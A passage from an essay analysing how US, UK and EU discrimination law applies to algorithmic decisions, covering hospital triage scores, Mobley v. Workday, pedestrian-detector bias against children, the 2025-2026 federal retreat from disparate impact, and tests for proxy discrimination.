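The European Court of Justice reached a similar result for insurance in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive required equal premiums for men and women but let member states exempt insurers that had accurate data showing a difference in risk. The Court struck out the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) cites the case to show that a predictor can be useful and still unlawful. The Court objected on the narrower ground that the exemption had no end date and so could defeat the directive's aim indefinitely. Insurers in the EU may still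 price by age.

### From pensions to survival

Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients who will die without it, a man and a woman with identical records. The hospital's model estimates that the woman has a 74 percent chance of surviving with the bed and the man 70 percent, and the difference is due entirely to sex. In 100 such pairs, always choosing the woman saves 74 people on average, while tossing a coin saves 72. But in about 18 of the pairs (0.70 × 0.26), the man would have lived with the bed and the woman would have died even with it. Those men are in the position of the women in *Manhart* who died early.

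If a court applied the reasoning of *Manhart* to Section 1557, the hospital couldn't use sex to choose between these two patients. Treating them as individuals would lead to two more deaths in every 100 cases than using sex would.

A court might not go that far, for three reasons. *Manhart* interpreted an employment statute, and the Constitution's test for sex allows a government to justify a distinction that Title VII would forbid. The subsidy argument also applies poorly to a bed. A pension fund can spread the cost of equality over 10,000 men at $2.47 each, but two patients cannot share one bed, so the one who doesn't get it bears the whole loss. Finally, the liver score uses sex to correct a creatinine result, not simply to forecast how long someone will live. But the correction is still an average, and a slightly built man whom it misdescribes could raise almost the same objection that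 the Court accepted in *Manhart*.

Congress treated age differently from sex. The Age Discrimination Act has an exception that probably covers the kidney score, and that exception is close to the defence that the Court rejected for sex. UK law also makes an exception for age. The law therefore allows an accurate survival model to use age much more freely than sex.

All of this concerns attributes used as predictors. A developer who gave women's survival more weight than men's could not defend that choice by claiming it made predictions more accurate.

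### Where in the software is the discrimination?

Code that multiplies every woman's score by 0.8 is an explicit classification, whatever the programmer's motives. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that this policy was disparate treatment under Title VII, even if its purpose was benevolent.

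The answer is less obvious when developers supply sex as one of 200 inputs and training sets its weight. The developers still chose to include sex, and the finished model treats two otherwise identical people differently because of it. A court would therefore have good reason to call this an explicit classification too. The same applies to the 1.33 points in the liver score.

If the developers delete the input and the model reconstructs sex from medications and past diagnoses, the rule no longer uses sex explicitly, and a challenger in the US has to prove discriminatory purpose. Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) summarises an article that draws a similar distinction. The article treats a rule written into the code as disparate treatment and a pattern learned from skewed data as disparate impact. A design choice that nobody tested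 for bias falls under a duty to investigate, which is still undeveloped. The article also warns that a good defence in one category can be useless or harmful in another. A company that says its model learned a pattern from the data has answered a charge of intent but conceded much of an impact claim.

This scheme is hard to apply to language models. They have no separate input for sex. Instead, a nurse might type that the patient is a 60-year-old woman. If changing "woman" to "man" changes the ranking, sex made the difference, even though no developer wrote a rule about it and the nurse only described the patient. One could argue that the hospital classified by sex when it sent the word to a system whose output depends on it. The hospital could respond that it did not know the word affected the ranking. American courts have not settled which argument is correct.

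### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched American case on automated decisions is about hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has depression and anxiety, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended the unequal effects of its tools. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about those effects, but under the appeals court's precedents awareness is not intent. Swisher sums up the dismissal by remarking that an algorithm has no intent, which is a broader claim than Lin made. Lin said Mobley could ask to restore the claims if he found evidence of intent, and she let the disparate impact claims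 go ahead.

The judge also refused to treat software more leniently than people. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's "agent", and she held that Workday could be one if its customers had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 is different, because it doesn't take part in the decision. During the hearing, she had described a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they would have no discriminatory intent, and unless the vendor could be held liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

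A hospital's supplier could do the same with a triage score. The laws attached to federal funding bind whoever receives it and don't mention agents, as Title VII does, so the supplier might escape a lawsuit where Workday did not.

Evidence of intent is hard to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege. Workday also does not have to produce its customers' applicant data, but it must produce the demographic reports it filed on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools itself and the reports could show what it knew.

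Letting companies withhold bias test results from plaintiffs makes the "because of" test even harder to meet. Those results are the most likely to show that a developer saw a disparity, and perhaps that it rejected a cheap fix. A company can now test thoroughly, withhold the results, and rely on plaintiffs' lack of proof. But if companies had to disclose the results, some might stop testing out of fear of what they would have to hand over.

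In the case against Workday, a ruling of 22 June 2026 let claims under California law proceed, along with one plaintiff's disability claim, which alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for the other claims. Workday says that the data in the case doesn't record anyone's age and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group. The court will hear the motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

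### Discrimination without intent

English law would treat Mobley's problem with intent differently. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue that some widely used algorithms may discriminate directly, even though nobody meant them to. This challenges the common view that biased algorithms are mainly a matter for indirect discrimination law. The distinction matters because an organisation can defend indirect discrimination as proportionate but usually cannot defend direct discrimination.

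The argument starts from *James v Eastleigh*, a British case about a swimming pool. The council let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she went in free and he paid 75 pence. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but it lost because everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay under its rule was a man. Weerts and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier article, call this inherent discrimination. A model that relied on a criterion so closely tied to a protected attribute would discriminate directly even if it had found the criterion by itself, provided that the criterion significantly influenced the result.

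Direct discrimination can also arise from a decision-maker's mental processes. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, notes that British law already allows a direct discrimination claim against a manager whose bias is unconscious. This reasoning might also extend to a triage model trained on the decisions of doctors who unconsciously gave women less urgent care. It would seem odd if copying the doctors' bias into software turned direct discrimination into indirect discrimination, which is easier to defend.

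Weerts and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that judges developed the law on unconscious bias by examining how particular people made decisions, and that it provides no test that anyone could apply to a model. They also accept that a model may be able to infer a patient's sex without using it. Almost any detailed medical record reveals a patient's sex, so a rule that treated every model with access to one as directly discriminatory would leave very few cases for indirect discrimination law.

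It is unsettled whether facial recognition that works less well for some groups discriminates directly or indirectly. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests that a system which fails to recognise Black women, because few appeared in its training data, could be discriminating directly by race. Weerts and colleagues illustrate indirect discrimination with a similar example, a ride-hailing company whose face checks make more errors for some groups, which the company might justify on grounds of passenger safety. Treating such cases as indirect discrimination fits *James* better, because these systems also fail to recognise some white people and correctly recognise many Black people. By the same reasoning, the vision system in the earlier example, which misjudged pedestrians with a stoop or a walking frame, would also discriminate indirectly, if the law applied to it at all.

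The UK's rules of proof also help claimants. Once a claimant shows facts from which a court could infer direct discrimination, the defendant must prove that the protected attribute was not the reason. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the user of an opaque model could prove this. An American plaintiff would first have to find evidence of intent, perhaps in test results that the company's lawyers are entitled to withhold.

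## When do unequal results break the law?

A plaintiff who can't prove intent to discriminate can still win in some settings if a neutral rule hits one group harder and nothing justifies it. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Workers at Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, needed a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test to get one of the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Neither requirement was significantly related to how well people did the work.

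The lower courts had found that the company did not mean to discriminate. That finding was generous to the company, which had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and, as the Office of Legal Counsel notes, introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The Supreme Court held that the company's intent did not matter, because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation."

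### The three steps

Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

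Duke Power lost because it could not justify its requirements, which is now the second step.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step, called the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that hires 50 percent of the men who apply and 35 percent of the women falls below that threshold, because 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. For the diploma requirement at Duke Power, the census figures give a ratio of 12 ÷ 34 = 0.35. The rule doesn't bind courts, which also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If an employer hires two men out of four and one woman out of four, the ratio is only 0.5, but with so few applicants the gap could easily be due to chance.

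The plaintiff must also say which practice caused the gap. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough. Congress kept the requirement in 1991 but added an exception that treats a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A neural network that mixes hundreds of inputs is a good candidate for that exception.

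### Indirect discrimination in Europe

UK and EU law use a similar sequence but place more of the burden on the defendant. In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground to stop tampering. Elsewhere it hung them at about 1.7 metres. A shopkeeper complained that she couldn't read her meter.

In 2015 the European Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court how to judge the practice if it was only indirect discrimination. The company would have to show that no less restrictive measure could have prevented the tampering, and the practice would still be unlawful if the disadvantage to residents was out of proportion to the aim. The shopkeeper was not Roma, but the Court let her rely on the EU's race directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

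An American plaintiff has to show that a better alternative exists, whereas a European defendant has to show that none does. Under the European test, but not the American one, a court can also strike down a practice that has no better alternative if it does too much harm for too little benefit.

Neither the UK nor the EU has a four-fifths rule. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates had passed a British civil service test at 40.3 percent of the rate of white candidates, for reasons nobody could explain. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it too, without having to show why. The employer could still try to justify the test. This ruling should help people judged by a model whose workings nobody can explain.

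### A detector that misses children

A self-driving car relies partly on a detector, a program that marks the people in each camera image. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects her, the car steers as if she were not there.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) divided the pedestrians in a large set of American driving images into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups. They found that detectors worked less well for the darker-skinned group, and that neither the time of day nor whether something partly hid the person explained the gap.

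Later work did not confirm that the problem is general. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the earlier study had covered one dataset and two general-purpose detectors. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's gender and age, and a third helped settle disagreements. For skin tone, the team used only the American dataset, which the earlier study had also used, because the European ones showed too few dark-skinned people.

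On average, the eight detectors missed 30.2 percent of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7 percent of dark-skinned ones, a difference that chance could explain. Three had a statistically significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. A plaintiff claiming racial disparate impact would therefore need figures for the particular detector in the car.

The result for age was much clearer. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. At night they missed 63 percent of children and 38 percent of adults. They missed men and women about equally by day, but at night they missed 36.6 percent of women and 33.2 percent of men. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains much of the age gap, because children take up less of the image and detectors tend to miss small figures.

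These miss rates measure how often detectors missed people in single images, not how often cars would hit them. A real car captures many images of the same person and often has radar or laser sensors as well. The sample also contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults.

The table compares two general-purpose detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, with MGAN, a pedestrian detector. The last column applies the four-fifths rule by dividing the share of children detected by the share of adults detected.

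| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Four-fifths ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 0.66 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 0.78 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 0.81 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 0.74 |

Of the three, only MGAN passes, although it misses the most children. Faster R-CNN misses far fewer children but fails. The rule also becomes easier to pass as detectors improve. A detector that missed 1 percent of adults and 5 percent of children would score 95 ÷ 99 = 0.96, despite being five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. The agencies designed the rule for hiring, where being selected is the benefit. For a harm, I think a court should consider both how often the system fails each group and how often it fails overall.

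### Who could sue?

Few American discrimination laws would help a child hit by a car with such a detector. Title VII covers only employment. Title VI covers race but not age, and private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under it for disparate impact since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

The Age Discrimination Act comes closer, because it protects people of every age in programmes that receive federal money. Under its regulations, a programme may rely on a neutral factor that affects age groups unequally only if that factor has a direct and substantial link to the programme's normal operation or to a statutory aim. The family of a child hit by a federally funded city shuttle could try to bring a claim under the Act. They would have to complain to the funding agency first, and the Act provides for a court order to stop the violation, not damages. The city would also argue, as before, that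 the law protects its passengers, not pedestrians.

Some states go further. California forbids discrimination by age, race, sex or disability in programmes that receive state money, and its regulations cover discriminatory effects. Illinois lets people sue state and local governments over unequal effects by race, national origin or gender, but not by age.

UK rules against age discrimination in services protect only adults, and a pedestrian is not the car company's customer. But British public authorities must consider equality when they make decisions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police broke this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A family could make a similar complaint about an authority that approved a car without asking how well it detects children.

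In practice an American family would probably sue for a defective product. In many states they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is close to the third step of the disparate impact test. They would not, however, have to compare children with adults, because a car that fails to detect 42 percent of children is dangerous even if it fails to detect adults just as often.

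### What would count as a better alternative?

Suppose that a state-funded shuttle in California uses YOLOX, and that a court applies the three steps.

The family first has to identify the practice, which would be the choice of this detector. The operator could answer that the shuttle also has radar and that the whole system detects children as reliably as adults. The claim fails if the operator has test results that prove this.

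If it doesn't, the operator has to justify using a detector that misses so many children, not just the need to detect pedestrians. The operator's best argument is that YOLOX is fast because it processes each image in a single stage, and that a slower detector might recognise a child too late to brake.

The family could then propose Faster R-CNN. It would miss 261 of every 1,000 children instead of 425, and 52 of every 1,000 adults instead of 126. If the shuttle's computer can run it fast enough, both groups would be safer and the operator would have little excuse for refusing. MGAN would be a bad proposal even though it narrows the gap between children and adults, because it would miss more of both groups, 465 of every 1,000 children and 336 of every 1,000 adults.

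Retraining may be better than either. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of eight detectors, found that further training of general-purpose detectors on pedestrian images reduced most of their biases. It compared people by pose, not by age or race. The side view, which is how a driver usually sees someone crossing the road, was among the riskiest. Hiding the lower body hurt detection 1.73 times as much as hiding the upper body. A walking frame can hide a person's legs, so this bias could easily make detectors worse at detecting disabled people.

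Cost could decide the case. In American employment law, an alternative must be equally effective even after counting its cost and other burdens. If better cameras added $2,000 to the cost of each shuttle, an operator relying on that standard could argue that they were not equally effective. A European court with jurisdiction could ask whether $2,000 per shuttle is too much to spend on detecting children better.

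### The federal retreat

Such claims have lost most of their support from the US government since April 2025.

- **April 2025.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard.
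- **December 2025.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules, as described earlier.
- **January 2026.** The housing department, HUD, proposed to delete its disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave the standard to the courts, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains. HUD does not appear to have made the change final. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists it as a proposal in a tracker that includes repeals from the middle of the year.
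- **April 2026.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act from July. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports critics' warning that discrimination will be much harder to challenge as lenders rely more on AI.
- **June 2026.** On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII. Two days later the Department of Transportation repealed its Title VI impact rules. It had considered keeping a version for some highway and transit cases but decided against it.
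- **July 2026.** The Education Department followed on 23 July (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)), and the health department a day later. Interior, Commerce and Agriculture have made similar repeals.
- **August 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced on 7 August that it would no longer bring disparate impact claims in any context. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* gives the date.

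The Transportation Department's repeal matters most for self-driving vehicles. Until June, the department could have acted against a federally funded shuttle service whose detector worked less well for some races, even if nobody intended the difference. Private plaintiffs already couldn't sue over unintended differences, so now no one can enforce Title VI against such a service without proving intent. The department says it may still use data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, but that would help little against an operator that bought a cheap detector and didn't look at the results.

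### Does liability push firms to decide by race?

The government's central argument is that fear of lawsuits leads firms to discriminate. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment and won. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a law with this effect makes the government responsible for racial decisions that the Constitution forbids it to make directly.

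If nearly every rule has unequal effects, the risk would be very wide. Heriot (2020) argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* that nearly every job qualification has such effects. She offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name one that made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and she had not had to pay. The FTC quotes her offer in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, which concludes that the only reliable protection from disparate-impact claims is to balance results by race. A footnote lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies."

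The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer could justify a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that common requirements, such as aptitude tests and high school graduation, are job-related. The Supreme Court struck down two very similar requirements in *Griggs*, but under the Office's approach the employer, Duke Power, would at least have started with the presumption in its favour.

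In November, the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson responded by arguing that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence that disparate-impact doctrine forces employers to discriminate, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The statute's text supports the first point, because an employer with a very unequal workforce still wins if its practices are necessary and nobody can identify a better alternative.

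*Ricci* also supports both sides. New Haven lost because it had no strong basis in evidence that it would be liable, so the law already punishes employers who discard fair results for fear of liability. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the city panicked anyway, which shows how strong the incentive to discard results is.

The strength of the government's argument depends on whether helping one group takes something from another. New Haven had a limited number of promotions, just as a hospital might have only 100 beds for 100 white and 100 Black patients who need them. If the hospital's score gives beds to 60 white and 40 Black patients, changing it to produce 50 of each takes beds from ten white patients. If the hospital made that change only to equalise the numbers, those ten patients could fairly complain that they lost their beds because of their race. Their complaint would be much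 weaker if the hospital was correcting a score that had overestimated their need.

A pedestrian detector is different because better training can help it detect more dark-skinned people without missing more light-skinned ones. The objection to quotas therefore has little force there. Checking for unequal results also has a large benefit, because a company that never compares groups may not learn that its cars miss so many children. Yet the federal change may discourage such checks. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

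### What survives

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the three steps, and private plaintiffs can still use them, as Derek Mobley is doing against Workday. The Fair Housing Act also still allows impact claims under the Supreme Court's interpretation in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Court added safeguards to keep such claims from forcing housing providers to adopt quotas. However, the surviving statutes mostly concern jobs and homes. AI systems are more likely to trade off harms in federally funded hospitals and transport, which the repealed rules covered.

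State law fills part of the gap. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York and Illinois, maintain that disparate impact liability is constitutional and say they will keep enforcing it. They argue that it removes needless barriers and exposes disguised discrimination. The guidance, dated 17 September 2026, covers healthcare, housing, lending, employment and education, according to a National Fair Housing Alliance press release, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). The guidance creates no new rights, so a patient in one of these states still needs a state or federal law that covers the hospital and the attribute.

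The Supreme Court may soon change the role of unequal results in proving intent. On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a challenge to a neutral school admissions policy in Montgomery County. It will decide whether the challengers must show that the racial group they say was targeted did worse overall than its share of applicants would predict. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the ruling could affect employment law too. If the Court decides they need not show this, a public hospital that adjusted a triage score to move beds from one racial group to another could face a claim from the first group even if that group still received more than its share.

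## When does a neutral fact stand in for a protected one?

Almost every fact about people is more common in some groups than in others, so unequal results alone do not show that a system is using one fact as a substitute for another. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) therefore count a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness to the decision-maker comes, "at least in part", from that unequal effect.

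Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. Adding race instead would probably leave membership almost as predictive. The higher price falls mostly on Black applicants, but this effect isn't what makes membership useful to the insurer, so on this definition membership is not a proxy for race.

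Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use "proxy" more broadly in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), where they describe relevant criteria that "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". If lung disease is more common in one group, that phrase would cover a triage score that uses lung function because lung failure can kill. It would also cover a score that uses postcode because postcode reveals race. Prince and Schwarcz would call only the postcode score proxy discrimination.

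### On purpose or by accident

In the mid-twentieth century, laws began to forbid American banks and insurers to consider race. Many responded by refusing to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Barocas and Selbst call hiding discrimination behind a neutral fact "masking". It is disparate treatment, because the firm chooses the neutral fact, here the neighbourhood, because of whom it will exclude.

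In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a worker whose pension was about to vest. The US Supreme Court held that this was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service and age are different. It would have been age discrimination if the company had targeted workers near vesting because it assumed they were old.

A test based on intent can also prohibit attempts to help a group. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, cites a Justice Department memorandum of July 2025 that lists "geographic targeting" among the neutral criteria that are unlawful under federal law if an organisation uses them to advantage people by race. Suppose a health department gives people in poor neighbourhoods priority for a scarce drug. On the Justice Department's view, the policy is lawful if the aim is to reach sicker people but unlawful if the aim is to reach more Black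 people, even if the postcodes are the same. The courts have not settled whether such an aim is enough to make a neutral rule unlawful.

Masking doesn't require the protected attribute to predict anything. Studies found that insurance redlining did not reflect the real risk in the areas insurers avoided. Unintended proxying, by contrast, happens only when the protected attribute carries information about the target variable. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) write in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that it is probably also more common than masking.

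### How a model finds substitutes

Training gives weight to inputs that help predict the outcome in past cases, so if developers delete an informative attribute, training gives more weight to the inputs that correlate with it. Prince and Schwarcz consider this inevitable when the deleted attribute is "directly predictive", meaning that no permitted data capture the same information more directly. Deleting the obvious substitutes as well only shifts the weight to less obvious ones. A model without genetic tests or family history might recover part of the same information from a person's movements, web browsing and shopping.

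What would stop the substitution depends on why the attribute predicts the outcome:

- Sometimes the attribute is the cause. The gene variant for Huntington's disease almost always produces the disease, so visits to a support group's website predict illness through the gene. Extra data would only make the substitute more accurate.
- Sometimes the attribute stands in for a cause that is hard to measure. Young women drive more carefully than young men on average, so an insurer's model will look for signs of sex if it has no data on care. Sensors that record sudden stops could remove the need.
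- Sometimes the cause is easy to measure but missing from the data. If a job requires height and the model has neither height nor sex, it may use applicants' television habits to infer sex, and through sex, height. Adding height would solve the problem.

Prince and Schwarcz distinguish causal, opaque and indirect proxy discrimination, and one model can involve all three. For example, women live longer than men partly because of hormones (causal), partly because of social roles that are hard to measure (opaque), and partly because they smoke less (indirect).

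The sex term in the American liver score is mostly an indirect case, since a scan could measure the muscle mass that sex stands in for. Age in a car crash is closer to an opaque one, because no camera can measure the strength of a pedestrian's bones. "Inevitable" is too strong for small formulas, though it fits a model with thousands of inputs much better. The American kidney score, for example, has only four inputs, which limits how well it can reconstruct a patient's race or sex.

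### Taking age out of walking pace

If developers can't prevent substitution by deleting data, they can try to measure and remove its effect. Prince and Schwarcz recommend a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor published in 2011. Developers first train the model with the protected attribute included, so that every other input keeps only the predictive power it has on its own. They then run the model as if everyone had the population's average value of that attribute.

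Walking pace can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Half of all pedestrians are old and half walk slowly. Old people make up 80 percent of slow walkers and 20 percent of brisk walkers.

| Risk of death if hit | Brisk walker | Slow walker |
|---|---|---|
| Young person, true risk | 8% | 12% |
| Old person, true risk | 28% | 32% |
| Estimate from pace alone | 12% | 28% |
| Estimate after the correction | 18% | 22% |

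A model that is given walking pace but not age estimates a slow walker's risk at 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 12 = 28 percent and a brisk walker's at 12 percent. Slow walking appears to add 16 points, but between two people of the same age it adds only 4. The other 12 come from age. The correction keeps the 4 points and removes the 12 by treating everyone as half old and half young.

Pace is a proxy for age if only part of its usefulness has to come from age. Hellman restates the definition more strictly, counting a fact as a proxy only if all of its predictive power comes from the protected attribute. She then objects that this definition misses a lender's use of postcode, which would still predict repayment after controlling for race because it also reflects income. Her objection works against the strict version, but the original wording would include postcode if even a little of its predictive power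 came from race. That wording would also include many other facts, so a court would need some threshold.

The correction can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a car has a 10 percent chance of hitting a brisk 20-year-old if it goes left and an 8 percent chance of hitting a slow 70-year-old if it goes right. With estimates based on pace alone, the expected harm is 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 on the left and 0.08 × 0.28 = 0.022 on the right, so the car goes left. After the correction, the expected harms are 0.0180 and 0.0176, so the car goes right. Given the true risks, going right in 1,000 such emergencies would kill about 26 old pedestrians, instead of the 8 young ones killed by going left. Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics may require something like this correction if it extends to estimates of injury. If the ban covers only the value of a life, the correction defeats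 the purpose of estimating injuries.

This method also has practical drawbacks. A company must collect the protected data and may be tempted to misuse an attribute once it learns how well that attribute predicts. Prince and Schwarcz also expect a constitutional challenge to any law that required American companies to process data on race in this way.

### Allowed and forbidden paths

The correction removes everything that pace reveals about age, whatever the system uses it for. A causal test is more selective. It uses a diagram of what influences what to check whether the protected attribute affects the decision along a forbidden path.

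A pedestrian's age can affect the car's decision through walking pace in two ways. Pace changes the chance of a collision, and there is no good reason to forbid the car from considering that. In the first invented example, the car also gives slow walkers a lower value weight, which German law forbids. Separately from pace, age affects how badly an impact injures someone, and whether German law allows the car to consider this is disputed.

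This test distinguishes uses that a counterfactual audit cannot, but it requires access to the system and agreement about the diagram. The law must also determine which paths to forbid, because the diagram can't show that. Race poses another difficulty because it is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping everything that followed from it the same.

A simpler version requires only a plausible causal story. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer that analyses photographs. Baggy eyes may indicate lack of sleep, which may shorten life, but no such story connects a hairstyle with an early death. New York's insurance regulator adopted a similar requirement in 2019 for life insurers that use outside data. But people can invent plausible stories for many correlations, and a fact can be a proxy even when its causal story is true. Prince and Schwarcz write that a variable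 with a causal link to the outcome can't be a proxy, but walking pace can both affect the chance of a collision and reveal age.

According to Hellman, the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds that a fact is a proxy if it picks out certain people as a result of past discrimination against their group. Postcode qualifies where segregation decided who lived in which district. The Facebook group probably doesn't, because families with a history of cancer would look for one another even in a perfectly just society. Walking pace doesn't qualify either, because people slow down with age whether or not they face discrimination.

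### How much does the result reveal?

Swisher proposes testing only the results, not the inputs, using mutual information, a measure of how much one fact reveals about another. With two groups of equal size, mutual information is 0 bits if a person's result gives no information about their group and 1 bit if it always identifies the group.

mutual information = sum over every combination of group and result of p(group, result) × log₂[p(group, result) ÷ (p(group) × p(result))]

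In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The four combinations of race and result make up 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent of all applicants. If race and result were unrelated, each would be 25 percent, so the two larger combinations are 1.6 times their expected size and the two smaller ones 0.4 times. The base-2 logarithms of 1.6 and 0.4 are 0.678 and −1.322, which gives

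0.80 × 0.678 − 0.20 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits.

Swisher suggests that a legislature might set a ceiling of 0.1 bits. If a system exceeded it, a court would presume proxy discrimination, and the operator would have to show a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design was available. Operators would also have to assess their systems before using them, including whether the results feed back into later data. Plaintiffs would have a much easier task than under disparate impact law because they would not have to work out which of a hundred inputs caused the gap.

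The table shows the measure for other results, each with 500 white and 500 Black people. The second column is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, as in the four-fifths rule.

| White and Black people selected | Ratio of rates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 400 and 100 | 0.25 | 0.278 bits |
| 340 and 160 | 0.47 | 0.096 bits |
| 300 and 200 | 0.67 | 0.029 bits |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 0.010 bits |

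A split of 60 to 40 percent fails the four-fifths rule but scores less than a third of the ceiling. Even a split of 68 to 32 percent stays under the ceiling. The last row is the most troubling for harm tradeoffs. If a hospital has ten beds for 1,000 patients and gives all ten to white patients, the figure is only about 0.01 bits, because almost everyone of either race goes without a bed and you can infer very little about race from the typical result. Swisher expects lawmakers to refine the test for different fields, and rationing would need a far lower ceiling than hiring.

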